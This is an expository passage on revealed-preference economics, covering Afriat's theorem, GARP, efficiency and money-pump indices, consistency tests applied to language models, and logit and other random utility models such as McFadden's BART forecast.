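Suppose now that the shopper buys (2, 4) at prices (2, 1) and (4, 2) at prices (1, 2). Each purchase costs £8 and the other basket would have cost £10, so neither is revealed preferred to the other and the purchases satisfy GARP. Afriat's inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ + 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 2λ₂. Setting both us to 0 and both λs to 1 satisfies them and gives the function min(2a + b, a + 2b) − 8. (The rule with two sums that fitted the original bread-and-cheese receipts came from the same construction, without the constant.)

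The function ln a + ln b also fits. It ranks baskets in the same order as the multiplication rule, so she again spends half her money on each good. With £8, she buys (2, 4) at prices (2, 1) and (4, 2) at prices (1, 2).

At prices (4, 1), with £8 to spend, the two functions predict different purchases. Under Afriat's function, (0, 8) scores 0 and (1, 4) scores −2, and no basket she can afford scores more than 0, so she should buy only cheese. The logarithmic function predicts (1, 4), with £4 spent on each good. The two earlier purchases don't favour either prediction. Both of those baskets would now cost more than £8, so her new choice could not be revealed preferred to either of them and could not complete a cycle. GARP therefore permits any basket that costs exactly £8, from all cheese to all bread.

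The observer can't tell which of the two baskets she likes better. They could keep both λs at 1 but set u₂ to 2 or −2 instead of 0. The function is then the smaller of 2a + b − 8 and a + 2b − c, where c is 6 or 10 instead of 8. All three versions fit her choices, but with c = 6 she prefers (4, 2), with c = 8 she is indifferent, and with c = 10 she prefers (2, 4). Fostel and colleagues prove that if every other basket was too expensive at every purchase, any ranking of all the baskets she bought fits some choice of numbers. They caution against reading too much into the function.

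At prices (1, 1) with £6 to spend, the versions with c = 6, 8 and 10 predict (4, 2), (3, 3) and (2, 4). A safer prediction relies on the data alone, and it comes from adding a possible purchase to the record and running the GARP test again. Suppose the shopper bought fewer than 2 loaves. She could have afforded (2, 4) instead, so her new basket would be revealed preferred to (2, 4). But when she bought (2, 4) at prices (2, 1), the new basket would have cost less than the £8 she spent, so (2, 4) is strictly revealed preferred to the new basket. That makes a cycle with a strict step, which GARP forbids. Similar reasoning rules out more than 4 loaves. If she is consistent and spends all her money, she will buy between 2 and 4 loaves.

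Afriat's function also produces ties on the menus used to build it. At prices (2, 1), for instance, it gives (0, 8) the same utility as the (2, 4) she bought. If the purchases satisfy the strong axiom, as these do, the observer can remove the ties by subtracting from each term a small penalty that grows with the distance from the basket she bought on that occasion.

Each new purchase also adds a term to the function, with its own coefficients, so after a thousand purchases the function is a minimum over a thousand expressions, though some may be redundant. If the shopper really spends half her money on each good, ln a + ln b fits all thousand purchases without any change.

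### When more data removes the disagreement

Another purchase can rule out a particular function. If she buys (1, 4) at prices (4, 1), then min(2a + b, a + 2b) − 8 no longer fits, because (0, 8) costs the same and scores higher. The minimum of 2a + b − 8, a + 2b − 8 and 4a + b − 10 fits all three purchases, but it still differs from the logarithmic function for other budgets. With £8 to spend at prices (1, 4), it predicts (8, 0), while the logarithmic function predicts (4, 1).

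Even so, the room for disagreement shrinks as the observer sees more purchases. Suppose her true utility function is ln a + ln b and the observer wants to know what she will buy at prices (1, 1) with £6. The original two purchases imply that she will buy between 2 and 4 loaves. With £35 to spend, she would buy 2.5 loaves and 3.5 portions at prices (7, 5), and 3.5 loaves and 2.5 portions at prices (5, 7). Once the observer sees these purchases too, GARP allows only between 2.5 and 3.5 loaves. Purchases at prices even closer to equal would narrow the range towards 3, the number she would actually buy.

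In 1978 Andreu Mas-Colell gave conditions under which this works for her whole preference relation. As Chambers and colleagues summarise the result, if the observer sees a rich enough sequence of purchases, any sequence of preferences that fits them converges to the only preference that fits her entire demand function, which gives the basket she would buy at every set of prices and every budget. The conditions include one on behaviour at the boundary and a requirement that her demand be "income-Lipschitz", which means roughly that an extra pound can change her purchases only by a limited amount. The result doesn't cover the shopper with utility a² + b², who has two best baskets whenever the prices are equal and so has no demand function in this sense.

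Direct choices between pairs of options avoid that difficulty, since the observer can offer her (5, 5) or (8, 0) and see which she takes. Chambers and colleagues study an observer who asks a person to choose from more and more pairs and, after each answer, picks a preference relation that fits all the answers so far. They prove that these relations converge to the same one, whichever fitting relations the observer picks along the way. If the person has a stable preference of the kind the observer is considering and always follows it, the relations converge to that preference.

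The theorem requires the observer to draw questions from a set of options that comes arbitrarily close to every possible option, and eventually to ask about every pair in that set. A gap in the questions would leave part of the chooser's preference unobserved.

The preferences must also be locally strict, meaning that whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options as close as one likes to x and y such that the one near x is strictly better than the one near y. This rules out total indifference, which would fit any answers, and "thick" regions of options that all tie with one another. If two locally strict preferences differ, people who hold them will answer some question in the sequence differently.

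The class of preferences must also be closed, meaning that the limit of any convergent sequence of preferences in the class is in the class too. In an example from Chambers and colleagues where this fails, the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and someone always prefers the larger. The observer considers a utility function that is 1 at 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at 0.01, and rises in a straight line back to 1 at 1. If the smallest number in any question so far is 0.02, this function fits every answer, but it implies that 0 is as good as 1. When the observer asks about smaller numbers, they can move the low point closer to 0 and the function will fit again. If they never ask about 0 itself, this can go on forever. Each of these preferences is locally strict, but their limit isn't, because 0 ties with everything. Chambers and colleagues add that if every locally strict preference is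 allowed, an observer can always find a sequence that fits all the answers and converges to total indifference.

For baskets of goods, the assumption that more is better removes the problem. Chambers and colleagues prove that if more of every good is always strictly better, and preferences satisfy a weak form of transitivity, the class of such preferences is closed and every preference in it is locally strict. The observer doesn't have to assume a formula for utility, such as the logarithmic one. If the person's preference has that form, the estimates will converge to it anyway. The estimates also converge when the person makes mistakes, provided that she is always more likely to choose the option she prefers and the observer picks the pairs at random. The observer then looks for the preference that contradicts the fewest of her choices.

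The estimates converge to a preference relation, not to a particular utility function. *Recovering Utility* cites Mas-Colell's 1977 theorem that there is always a way to assign utility functions to preferences so that the functions converge when the preferences do. He thought there was probably no simple way to construct the assignment. It also won't necessarily give a function in the form an economist wants, such as one that separates a person's beliefs from how much she values money.

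## Measuring inconsistency in real choices

People who make dozens of choices nearly always violate GARP somewhere, so requiring perfect consistency would rule out a utility function for almost everyone. Economists therefore measure how badly the choices violate GARP and compare the result with what they would expect from someone choosing at random.

### The efficiency index

Afriat's efficiency index measures how much money an observer must assume a buyer is willing to waste for her purchases to make sense. At efficiency level e, a number between 0 and 1, basket i counts as directly revealed preferred to basket j only if pᵢ·xⱼ ≤ e pᵢ·xᵢ, meaning that basket j would have cost at most a fraction e of what she spent on basket i. If it would have cost less than that, the preference is strict. Lowering e removes comparisons, which makes GARP easier to satisfy. The index is the highest level e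 can reach before the purchases fail GARP. As *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) recounts, Afriat proved that purchases satisfy GARP at level e exactly when some utility function fits them at that level.

The consumer who failed the weak axiom bought (4, 2) at prices (2, 1) and (2, 4) at prices (1, 2). She spent £10 each time, and the other basket would have cost £8. If e is above 0.8, each basket is still strictly preferred to the other. At 0.8 neither preference is strict and the purchases pass, so her index is 0.8.

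We can interpret this number by scoring each basket as loaves × portions. Both of her baskets score 8. She could have scored 12.5 each time with £10, but at most 8 with £8. She therefore behaves like someone who maximises loaves × portions but wastes a fifth of her money.

Breaking the cycle at one step is enough to remove a violation. If the prices on the second occasion had been (2, 3), she would have spent £16 on (2, 4) when (4, 2) cost £14, which is 87.5% as much. Her index would then be 0.875, even though the figure for the other comparison is still 80%. The buyer who cycled through bread, cheese and olives has an index of only 0.5, because every week she passed up an item that cost half as much as the one she bought.

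An exact tie in cost can hide a violation from the index. Suppose someone buys (4, 2) at prices (1, 1), when (2, 4) would have cost the same £6. She then buys (2, 4) for £10 at prices (1, 2), when (4, 2) would have cost £8. She fails GARP, but any reduction in e, however small, removes the first comparison, so her index is 1. *Revealed Rationality* proves that an experimenter can avoid this by drawing prices independently at random from a continuous range. The chance of an exact tie is then zero, provided each choice uses up its budget and depends only on that round's prices and budget.

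### Counting choices and pumping money

The Houtman-Maks index is the size of the largest set of choices that satisfies GARP, usually given as a share of all the choices. If dropping one of a shopper's ten purchases removes every violation, she scores 9 out of 10. The index does not depend on how much money was at stake.

The money pump index, which Federico Echenique, SangMok Lee and Matthew Shum proposed in 2011, measures how much a trader could make from the inconsistency. In the pair that scored 0.8, she paid £10 for (4, 2) at the first prices and £10 for (2, 4) at the second. Each basket cost £8 at the other prices, so a trader could buy both for £16 and sell them to her for £20. The £4 profit divided by the £20 of sales gives an index of 0.2. If the purchases contain several cycles, the observer can report the average index or the highest.

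These measures can rank the same people differently. Suppose three shoppers make ten purchases each. Ann's only violation of GARP is the pair just described. Bea has five separate pairs that violate GARP, but in each case the other basket would have cost 95% of what she spent. Cleo's only violation is the pair with the exact tie.

| Shopper | Efficiency index | Houtman-Maks index | Money pump index (worst cycle) |
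|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.8 | 9/10 | 0.2 |
| Bea | 0.95 | 5/10 | 0.05 |
| Cleo | 1 | 9/10 | 0.125 |

Bea looks more consistent than Ann if the observer considers the money at stake, but less consistent if the observer counts choices. Cleo looks more consistent than Bea on the efficiency index but less consistent on the money pump index, which adds up the losses at every step of the cycle. The money pump index can also jump after a tiny change in price. If (2, 4) had cost Cleo a penny more than the £6 she spent, she would have passed GARP and her money pump index would have fallen from 0.125 to 0.

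An observer can also assume that people maximise utility only approximately. In *A comprehensive revealed preference approach to approximate utility maximisation*, Dziewulski (2021) supposes that people take an option if its utility is not much lower than that of anything else on the menu. They may be indifferent between A and B and between B and C, but not between A and C, just as someone might not taste an extra grain of sugar but would notice a spoonful. Ann's choices still don't fit this model if she always notices when one basket has more of everything than another. But at prices (2, 1) she could have bought (2.5, 5), which has 25% more of each good than (2, 4), and her choices do fit if she overlooks differences of up to 25%. This 25% equals 1/0.8 − 1, and Dziewulski shows that the model is closely tied to the efficiency index in general. The observer can still recover preferences and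 predict new choices under this model, although less precisely than for an exact maximiser.

### How often random choices would pass

A high score is only informative if an inconsistent person would probably have scored lower. For example, suppose someone has £10 to spend on bread and cheese, and picks a random point on each of two budget lines. Bread costs £2 a loaf and cheese £1 a portion the first time, and the prices are swapped the second time. She fails only if she buys more than 3⅓ loaves the first time and more than 3⅓ portions of cheese the second time. Each has a probability of 1/3, so she fails with probability 1/9 and passes with probability 8/9, even though she chooses at random.

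Stephen Bronars proposed this comparison with random choosers in 1987. Choi, Fisman and colleagues (2007), in *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty*, applied it to an experiment with two goods. They simulated 25,000 random choosers for each of three lengths of experiment:

| Choices per person | No violations | Index above 0.95 | Index above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
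| 10 | 20.2% | 37.3% | 50.6% |
| 25 | 4.3% | 14.3% | 28.9% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 0.05% |

An index of 0.92 is therefore unremarkable after ten choices but very hard to reach by luck after fifty. Comparing scores from experiments of different lengths requires a table like this.

More goods make the test weaker. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, prove that for a fixed number of purchases, the share of possible choices that violate GARP shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows, provided that relative prices keep varying. Every violation involves a cycle, and in at least one step of the cycle the shopper could have afforded a basket from another week even though goods were, on average, more expensive relative to her budget than in that other week. A shopper who chooses at random spreads her money across many goods, so the cost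 of that basket rises by roughly the average and she usually could not have afforded it.

Crawford and Tian simulated prices with variation matched to that in the grocery purchases of 2,100 Denver households. With ten purchases, more than 90% of possible choices satisfy GARP once there are nine goods. Even with fifty purchases, 95% satisfy it at twenty goods. Satisfying GARP in grocery shopping is therefore very weak evidence that a household maximizes a utility function. Assuming more about the utility function makes the test stricter. With 24 goods and ten purchases, 99.96% of possible choices satisfy GARP, but only 0.5% fit a utility function that is a sum of six functions, each covering four goods.

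Random choice is also a crude picture of irrationality. In the example with two budgets, someone who never buys more than three loaves can't fail the test, however erratic she is otherwise. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2026) describes a more realistic benchmark by James Andreoni and colleagues, who drew the simulated choices from those that people had actually made. Without specifying how an irrational person would choose, the paper's own approach assumes that a small change in prices or income can change a person's purchases only by a limited amount. With enough randomly drawn budgets, any rule that fits the data must then be close to the person's actual behaviour. Someone whose behaviour is far from every utility maximiser's will therefore eventually fail, and the paper's theorem gives a sufficient number of observations.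 To use the theorem, the observer has to know how sharply purchases can respond to prices, and in practice may not.

### What people score

In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, 93 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, each made 50 choices. In each round, the computer drew a budget line, and the subject divided tokens between two accounts by clicking on a point on the line. The computer picked one account at random, and only the tokens in that account counted, so putting everything in the cheaper account was a gamble and holding equal amounts in both was safe. At the end, each subject was paid for one round, at 50 cents a token.

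Most subjects scored only slightly below a perfect 1, far above the random choosers' average of 0.60. Nine of the 93 scored below 0.80. For most of the others, some utility function fits their choices if the observer allows for a small amount of waste, and luck can't explain the fit.

But the functions differed greatly from one subject to another. One person kept nearly equal numbers of tokens in the two accounts whatever the prices. Another, with a few exceptions, spent nearly equal amounts on each, as the function ln a + ln b predicts. Nor does a high score show that people maximise expected utility. Choi and colleagues fitted 80 of the subjects with the function

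min{αu(x) + u(y), u(x) + αu(y)},

where x and y are the tokens in the two accounts and u is the utility of a payment. When the accounts are equally likely to pay, α = 1 gives expected utility, and a larger α puts extra weight on the worse outcome. The estimate was above 1 for 56 of the 80.

Students and staff at a leading university may be unusually consistent. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran nearly the same experiment online with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Scores varied widely. Younger people and those with higher incomes or more education were more consistent. Households had 15–19% more wealth when the person in charge of their finances scored one standard deviation higher, after allowing for income, education, occupation and family structure.

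The researchers take this as evidence that the score reflects an ability to make good decisions outside the laboratory too. This is only a correlation, but it would be hard to explain if the scores were just noise. Each person's score is less reliable than the Berkeley scores because participants made only 25 choices, and with that few, more than a quarter of random choosers score above 0.90. The index also doesn't show whether an inconsistency came from a slip of the mouse, a simplified rule or a change of mind, which an observer would need to know to correct someone's mistakes.

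### Splitting preferences into a utility and a cycle

An observer who knows how strongly a person prefers each option to the others can split those preferences into a part that a utility function explains and a cyclic part, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Mathematicians call this a Hodge decomposition. The observer might learn the strengths by asking how much the person would pay to swap one option for another.

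Suppose she prefers A to B by 3 and B to C by 3, but is indifferent between A and C. No utilities match this, because she should then prefer A to C by 6. When every pair has been compared, the observer can find the best-fitting utilities by adding up each option's margins over the others, counting a margin as negative when she prefers the other option, and dividing by the number of options. A gets (3 + 0)/3 = 1, B gets (−3 + 3)/3 = 0 and C gets (−3 + 0)/3 = −1. Only differences between utilities matter, so the observer can add 1 to each to get 2, 1 and 0.

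These utilities imply that A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1 and A beats C by 2. Subtracting them from the original strengths leaves A over B by 2, B over C by 2 and C over A by 2, which is a pure cycle of strength 2. The squared strengths of the two parts add up to those of the original preferences. The utilities contribute 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 and the cycle contributes 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, which add up to the original 9 + 9 + 0 = 18. By this measure, utility accounts for a third of her preferences. If some pairs are missing, the observer can find the utilities by least squares, and they are still unique, apart from the zero point, as long as the comparisons connect all the options.

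The decomposition differs from looking for the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons. Suppose she prefers A to B by 1, B to C by 1 and C to A by 10. The decomposition gives A, B and C utilities of −3, 0 and 3, which contradicts the two weak preferences but keeps the strong one. The ranking A, B, C would contradict only the strong one. If all three preferences had the same strength, the decomposition would rate the options equal, while the other method would have to break the cycle at an arbitrary point. The decomposition is also much easier to compute, since finding the ranking with the fewest contradictions becomes impractical as the number of options grows.

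This method always produces some utilities, even for someone whose preferences are mostly cyclic, so the observer also needs to report the size of the cyclic part. The shares depend on the scale too, and would change if the observer measured the strengths in square roots of pounds.

### Testing language models

Researchers have given the same budget tests to language models. According to *Revealed Rationality*, Chen and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in 2023 to divide budgets in tasks about risk, time, sharing money with others, and food. Its average efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four, higher than people score in comparable experiments. The tasks had only two goods and fairly few budgets, though the researchers checked that their tests had enough power for their purposes.

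Later results were more mixed. A 2025 experiment by Wen found that telling a model to act as a biotechnology expert or an economist made it substantially less consistent with GARP. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choices. It is also unclear whether a model's answers under different prompts come from a single agent, as the theory requires.

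In *Revealed Rationality*, Isaiah Andrews proposes using the tests in training as well as evaluation. A developer would give the model a fixed role, generate budget problems, record its choices and lower its training score by 1 minus the efficiency index. Nobody has to supply correct answers. If the developer describes the same problem in several ways, the penalty also falls on a model whose choices depend on the wording.

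Andrews proposes similar penalties for probabilities and for choices under uncertainty. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5. At those odds, someone can charge 30p for a bet that pays 50p if it rains, and 25p for a bet that pays 50p if it doesn't. They collect 55p and pay out 50p whatever the weather, so they make 5p and the penalty is 0.05.

The test for choices under uncertainty is stricter than GARP. Suppose a model can buy heads tickets, which pay £1 if a coin lands heads, and tails tickets, which pay £1 if it lands tails. When heads tickets cost £2 and tails tickets cost £1, it buys 4 heads tickets and 2 tails tickets. When both cost £1, it buys 2 heads tickets and 8 tails tickets. These purchases satisfy GARP, because the second basket would have cost £12 at the first prices, more than the £10 the model spent. But if the model maximises expected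 utility and is not risk-seeking, the first purchase implies that it assigns heads at least twice the probability of tails, while the second implies that it assigns tails at least the probability of heads. Andrews adapts an axiom by Echenique and Kota Saito that detects such conflicts, and proves that his penalty is zero exactly when one set of beliefs and one concave utility function explain all the choices. He found no published study that had run this test on a language model.

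Andrews's results are mathematical, and he did not train a model with any of the penalties. The closest evidence he cites is from Victor Aguiar and Nail Kashaev, who in 2026 fine-tuned a forecasting model on artificial data that satisfied GARP and found that it predicted consumers' choices substantially better. Andrews also suggests that the GARP penalty may matter more in richer settings than the two-good tasks given to GPT-3.5, but the simulations by Crawford and Tian suggest that extra goods alone would make it matter less. A developer would need many more budgets to compensate, although collecting choices from a language model is much cheaper than collecting them from people.

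Andrews stresses that a model can satisfy every axiom and still have terrible goals. Researchers who fit utility functions to language models examine this possibility directly. A shopping assistant that spent every budget entirely on bread would have an efficiency index of 1, whatever its user wanted to eat. A subject in the Berkeley experiment who put every token in the first account would also have scored 1, even in rounds where the second account was equally likely to pay and its tokens cost half as much.

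## Fitting noisy choices with random utility models

Suppose someone picks rye bread over white on seven mornings out of ten. A utility function fits her choices exactly only if it gives both breads the same number. The same is true if she picks rye on 99 mornings out of 100, so an exact fit can't distinguish the two cases. A random utility model can, because it gives each option a fixed utility and adds random noise to it on each occasion. The agent picks the option with the highest total, so the more often she picks rye, the larger the gap between the fixed utilities must be.

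*Preferences and How to Learn Them*, a set of lecture notes on how economists estimate preferences, lists three reasons why real choices break the axioms: people make mistakes or are unsure, their preferences may not satisfy the axioms, and data often mix the choices of people who want different things. An economist estimating demand for a train service has all three problems, and usually sees each passenger only a few times. To predict how many passengers would switch to the bus if the fare went up by 10%, she needs choice probabilities, which a GARP test does not provide.

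### From handwriting samples to the logit formula

The psychologist Louis Thurstone published the basic idea in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* in 1927. He started from the fact that people who compare the same two handwriting samples on different occasions don't always give the same answer. He supposed that each look at a sample produces an impression of its quality, and that these impressions vary around a most common value. He defined the scale of quality so that the impressions of each sample follow a normal distribution.

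In the simplest version of his theory, the impressions of every sample vary independently and by the same amount. Because both impressions vary, the gap between two samples is √2 times the normal score for the proportion of people or occasions favouring the better one. If 73% of judgements favour sample A, the normal score is 0.61 and the gap is 0.87, measured in standard deviations of a single sample's impressions.

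Duncan Luce reached a similar model in 1959 by putting a condition directly on the probabilities. If someone chooses rye three times as often as white when those are the only breads, she should keep the same ratio between them when the shop also has bagels. It follows that each option has a positive weight, and the agent chooses it with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight of everything on the menu.

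The economist Daniel McFadden turned these ideas into a practical method in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, which he circulated in 1972 and published in 1974. He wrote utility in terms of measurable quantities, such as cost and travel time, and estimated how much each one mattered. He also interpreted the noise differently, since the probabilities can describe a population whose tastes differ, even if nobody in it chooses at random. As he later explained in ACCESS Magazine (2002), he had noticed in the 1960s that when tastes differ, self-interest leads some people to one option and some to another. A change in cost moves the tipping point between the two groups.

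McFadden's model, the logit, assumes that the noise on each option is independent and follows a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below t is exp(−exp(−t)). The density is bell-shaped with a longer tail on the right, and Imbens and Wooldridge (2007) give its mean as 0.58 and its variance as 1.65.

To derive the choice probabilities, let uᵢ be the fixed utility of option i, let wᵢ = exp(uᵢ) be its weight, and let W be the sum of the weights over the menu. Also let s = exp(−t).

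1. The probability that option i's total, utility plus noise, is below t is exp(−wᵢs).
2. The noises are independent, so the probability that every total is below t is the product of these terms, which is exp(−Ws). The highest total on the menu therefore has probability density Ws·exp(−Ws) at t.
3. The probability density for option i having a total of t while all the others are lower is wᵢs·exp(−wᵢs) × exp(−(W − wᵢ)s), which equals wᵢs·exp(−Ws).
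4. Dividing the third step by the second gives wᵢ/W. Whatever the highest total happens to be, the probability that it belongs to option i is wᵢ/W.

The logit formula is therefore

P(i) = exp(uᵢ) / (sum of exp(uⱼ) over every option j on the menu).

This is Luce's rule with exp(uᵢ) as the weight of option i. If rye, white and bagels have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each weight by this total gives choice probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

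With only two options, the formula depends on the gap between their utilities. A gap of 1 gives the better option a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. Working backwards, if someone picks rye over white 73% of the time, the gap is ln(0.73/0.27), which is almost exactly 1. (Thurstone's formula gives 0.87 for the same percentage because it uses a different noise distribution and a different unit.)

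Data can contradict the logit. If rye beats white 73% of the time and white beats bagels 73% of the time, each utility gap is 1, so the gap between rye and bagels must be 2 and rye must beat bagels 88% of the time. If rye beats bagels only 73% of the time, no utilities make the logit fit exactly. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, point out that real data usually cover neither every menu nor every pair, and work out what the Luce rule implies for any collection of menus.

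### Gaps, noise and indifference

Adding 5 to every option's utility changes no choice, because each option's total of utility and noise goes up by 5. Multiplying all the utilities and noise by 10 changes no choice either. So even unlimited choices identify only the gaps between utilities, relative to the size of the noise. *Multiple Choice*, a chapter of an econometrics textbook, describes the usual solution, which is to set one option's utility to zero and fix the scale of the noise by convention.

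A noisy chooser looks the same as a nearly indifferent one. Suppose two people each pick rye over white 55% of the time, which is a utility gap of 0.2 relative to the noise. The first hardly cares which bread she gets, so small whims decide it. The second has a preference for rye that is ten times as strong, but she shops while talking on the phone and often grabs the wrong loaf, so her noise is also ten times as large. Always giving them rye would help the second person ten times as much, but we can't tell from their bread choices alone which person is which.

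Choice frequencies also don't show what the noise consists of. The second person would be glad to have rye every day if she sometimes grabs the wrong loaf by mistake, but if her tastes change from morning to morning, she would be sorry to get rye on 45% of mornings. *Preferences and How to Learn Them* mentions one common response, which is to treat the noise as a mistake and act on the fixed utilities alone. The observer chooses that interpretation, and the logit fits equally well without it.

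### Utilities made from attributes

A separate utility for each option says nothing about an option that nobody has chosen yet. McFadden's models avoid this by writing utility as a sum of attributes multiplied by weights. For a journey, that might be

u = −a × cost in pounds − b × minutes.

Suppose a commuter chooses between a bus and a train on 200 mornings. The bus always costs £2 and takes 40 minutes, and the train always costs £4. On 100 mornings the train takes 30 minutes, and she chooses it 50 times. On the other 100 the train is an express that takes 20 minutes, and she chooses it 73 times.

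The observer fits the weights by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the choices she actually made as probable as possible. For any a and b, the logit gives a probability for each of her 200 choices. The observer adds up the logarithms of these probabilities and adjusts a and b until the sum can't go any higher. (With base 2 logarithms and the sign reversed, the same sum counts the bits needed to record her choices.)

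With a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the slower train has the same utility as the bus, because the ten minutes saved are worth the extra £2. The express has a utility 1 higher than the bus. The model then predicts a 50% chance that she takes the slower train and a 73% chance that she takes the express, which matches what she did. The sum of the logarithms is −127.6. If the observer halves b to 0.05, the model predicts 38% for the slower train and 50% for the express, and the sum falls to −141.7. That makes her choices about 1.3 million times less probable, so 200 mornings are more than enough to reject the lower value.

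The scale of the noise changes a and b by the same factor, which cancels out of their ratio. Here b/a is 0.2, which means a minute is worth 20p to her. So an observer can measure utility gaps in pounds without knowing the size of the noise in any underlying unit of utility.

Suppose the city opens a tram that costs £3 and takes 15 minutes. With the weights above, the bus has a utility of −5, the express −4 and the tram −3. These are the same gaps as for the three breads, so the model predicts that she will take the tram on 67% of mornings, the express on 24% and the bus on 9%. The model can make this prediction even though she has never seen a tram, because it assumes that only cost and time matter to her. The prediction will be wrong if trams make her travel-sick.

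### The BART forecast

McFadden tested this kind of prediction on the Bay Area Rapid Transit system, or BART, a railway then under construction around San Francisco. His team surveyed travellers in 1972 and 1973, before they could have used it, fitted a model to the journeys they were already making, and forecast how they would get to work once the trains were running. In 1975 the team interviewed the same people again. ACCESS Magazine printed the comparison:

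| Way of getting to work | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% |

The official forecast for BART's share had been about 15%. It was based loosely on a "gravity model", in which the flow of travellers between two zones of a city, like the attraction between two masses, grows with their size and shrinks with the travel time between them. BART also overestimated its total ridership. According to another article in ACCESS Magazine, BART initially forecast 258,500 riders for 1975, but the actual number was 131,400.

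The forecast for BART was close, but McFadden admitted in ACCESS Magazine that his team had been, to some extent, "right for the wrong reasons". They overestimated how far people would walk to public transport and how many would keep using buses once BART was open. In the table, the predicted share for bus and BART together is 21.2%, and the actual share was 18.4%. Still, their forecast was much better than the official one. It was out by a few percentage points for four kinds of transport, one of which did not yet exist.

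### Red buses and blue buses

Luce's condition on ratios is known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the tram example, the commuter took the express 2.7 times as often as the bus before the tram opened, and the logit predicts that she will do the same afterwards. It therefore predicts that the tram will replace express and bus trips in proportion to how often she took each. If the tram is much more like a train than a bus, this prediction is probably wrong.

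Gérard Debreu pointed out the problem in 1960, and it is now usually explained with buses. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a blue bus. The bus company adds a red bus, identical except for its colour. Drivers have no reason to switch, so the shares should be 50% for the car and 25% for each bus. But the logit gives the car and the blue bus equal utilities, and the red bus must have the same utility as the blue one, so it predicts a third each, with a sixth of commuters switching from the car to a bus.

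The error comes from assuming that the noise is independent. Someone who takes the bus because she likes to read on the way to work likes red and blue buses for the same reason, so the noise on the two should rise and fall together. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the independence condition "quite unrealistic in many choice situations". They proposed a model with normal noise, as in Thurstone's theory, that allows the noise on different options to be correlated.

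The nested logit applies the simple formula in two stages. The commuter first chooses between the car and a bus, and then between the two bus colours. In the lecture slides *Nested logit*, Bierlaire gives the value of the bus nest as the expected utility of the better bus. If each bus has utility V, this is V + (ln 2)/μ, where μ is larger when the noise separating the two buses is smaller. Suppose the car and each bus have a utility of 0. If μ is 1, the nest is worth 0.69 and buses get two thirds of the commuters, as in the ordinary logit. If μ is 2, they get 59%, and if μ is 10, they get 52%. As μ grows, the share approaches the correct 50%. The observer can estimate μ from choices, but has to decide which options to group together.

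The mixed logit instead lets the weights differ from person to person. Suppose that for half the town the car has a utility 4 higher than a bus, and for the other half 4 lower. With one bus, the logit predicts that 98% of the first group and 2% of the second will drive, which is half the town. With two buses, those shares fall to 96.5% and 0.9%, or 48.7% of the town. Independence of irrelevant alternatives holds for each person but not for the town as a whole, because the new bus takes nearly all its passengers from people who already took the bus. To fit this model, the observer must estimate how tastes are distributed across the town as well as their average.

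The observer also needs the right kind of data to fit correlated tastes. Thurstone had already noticed that if every pair of samples could have its own correlation, there would always be more unknowns than equations, so he assumed the same correlation for every pair. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove that with three or more options and correlated normal noise, infinitely many combinations of average utilities and correlations give exactly the same probabilities for every pair, so choices between pairs can't determine which combination is correct.

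In the bus example, choices between pairs don't reveal how commuters would choose from the full menu. The town splits 50–50 between any two of the car, the blue bus and the red bus. That is compatible with a third of commuters choosing each option when all three are available, but also with half of them choosing the car. Only the choice between all three shows which is right. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that choices from menus of three are also enough for any number of options. These choices identify all the average utilities and correlations, apart from the arbitrary zero and unit, provided that the noise is normal and no option's utility is completely determined by the others.

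### When an extra option makes another more popular

Correlated noise can't explain every effect of the menu. In a hypothetical example from *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), 70% of people choose a trip to Paris over a trip to London, both with free coffee. The organiser then adds a third trip, to London without the coffee. Nobody has a reason to choose it, but the share choosing London with coffee rises from 30% to 40%.

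In a random utility model, adding an option can't increase how often another is chosen, unless the change in the menu alters the utilities or the noise. Each trip's total on a given occasion is its utility plus noise, and London with coffee can have the highest total of the three only if it also beats Paris. It beats Paris 30% of the time, so its share can't rise above 30%, whatever the distribution of the noise. Experimenters have found that adding an option can increase another's share when people choose between gambles, products or shapes, and also when jays and honeybees choose.

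Psychologists call this the attraction effect, because the inferior trip draws people to the one it resembles. They usually study it alongside two other effects. In the similarity effect, a new option takes most of its customers from the option it most resembles, as the red bus does. In the compromise effect, adding a more extreme option makes the one now in the middle look like a sensible compromise. Both effects can reverse which of the two original options is more popular, which the logit rules out. But some random utility model with correlated noise can still fit, as long as neither original option gains customers.

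Other reversals arise because the menu carries information. Srivastava and Schrater, in *Rational inference of relative preferences*, discuss a story by Luce and Howard Raiffa about a diner who orders salmon when a restaurant offers only salmon and steak, but switches to steak after learning that it also serves frog legs. In their model, salmon has a desirability of 0.7 in a cheap restaurant and 0.3 in a good one, and steak has the reverse. If the diner infers from the frog legs that the restaurant has a 60% chance of being good, salmon is worth 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46 and steak is worth 0.54.

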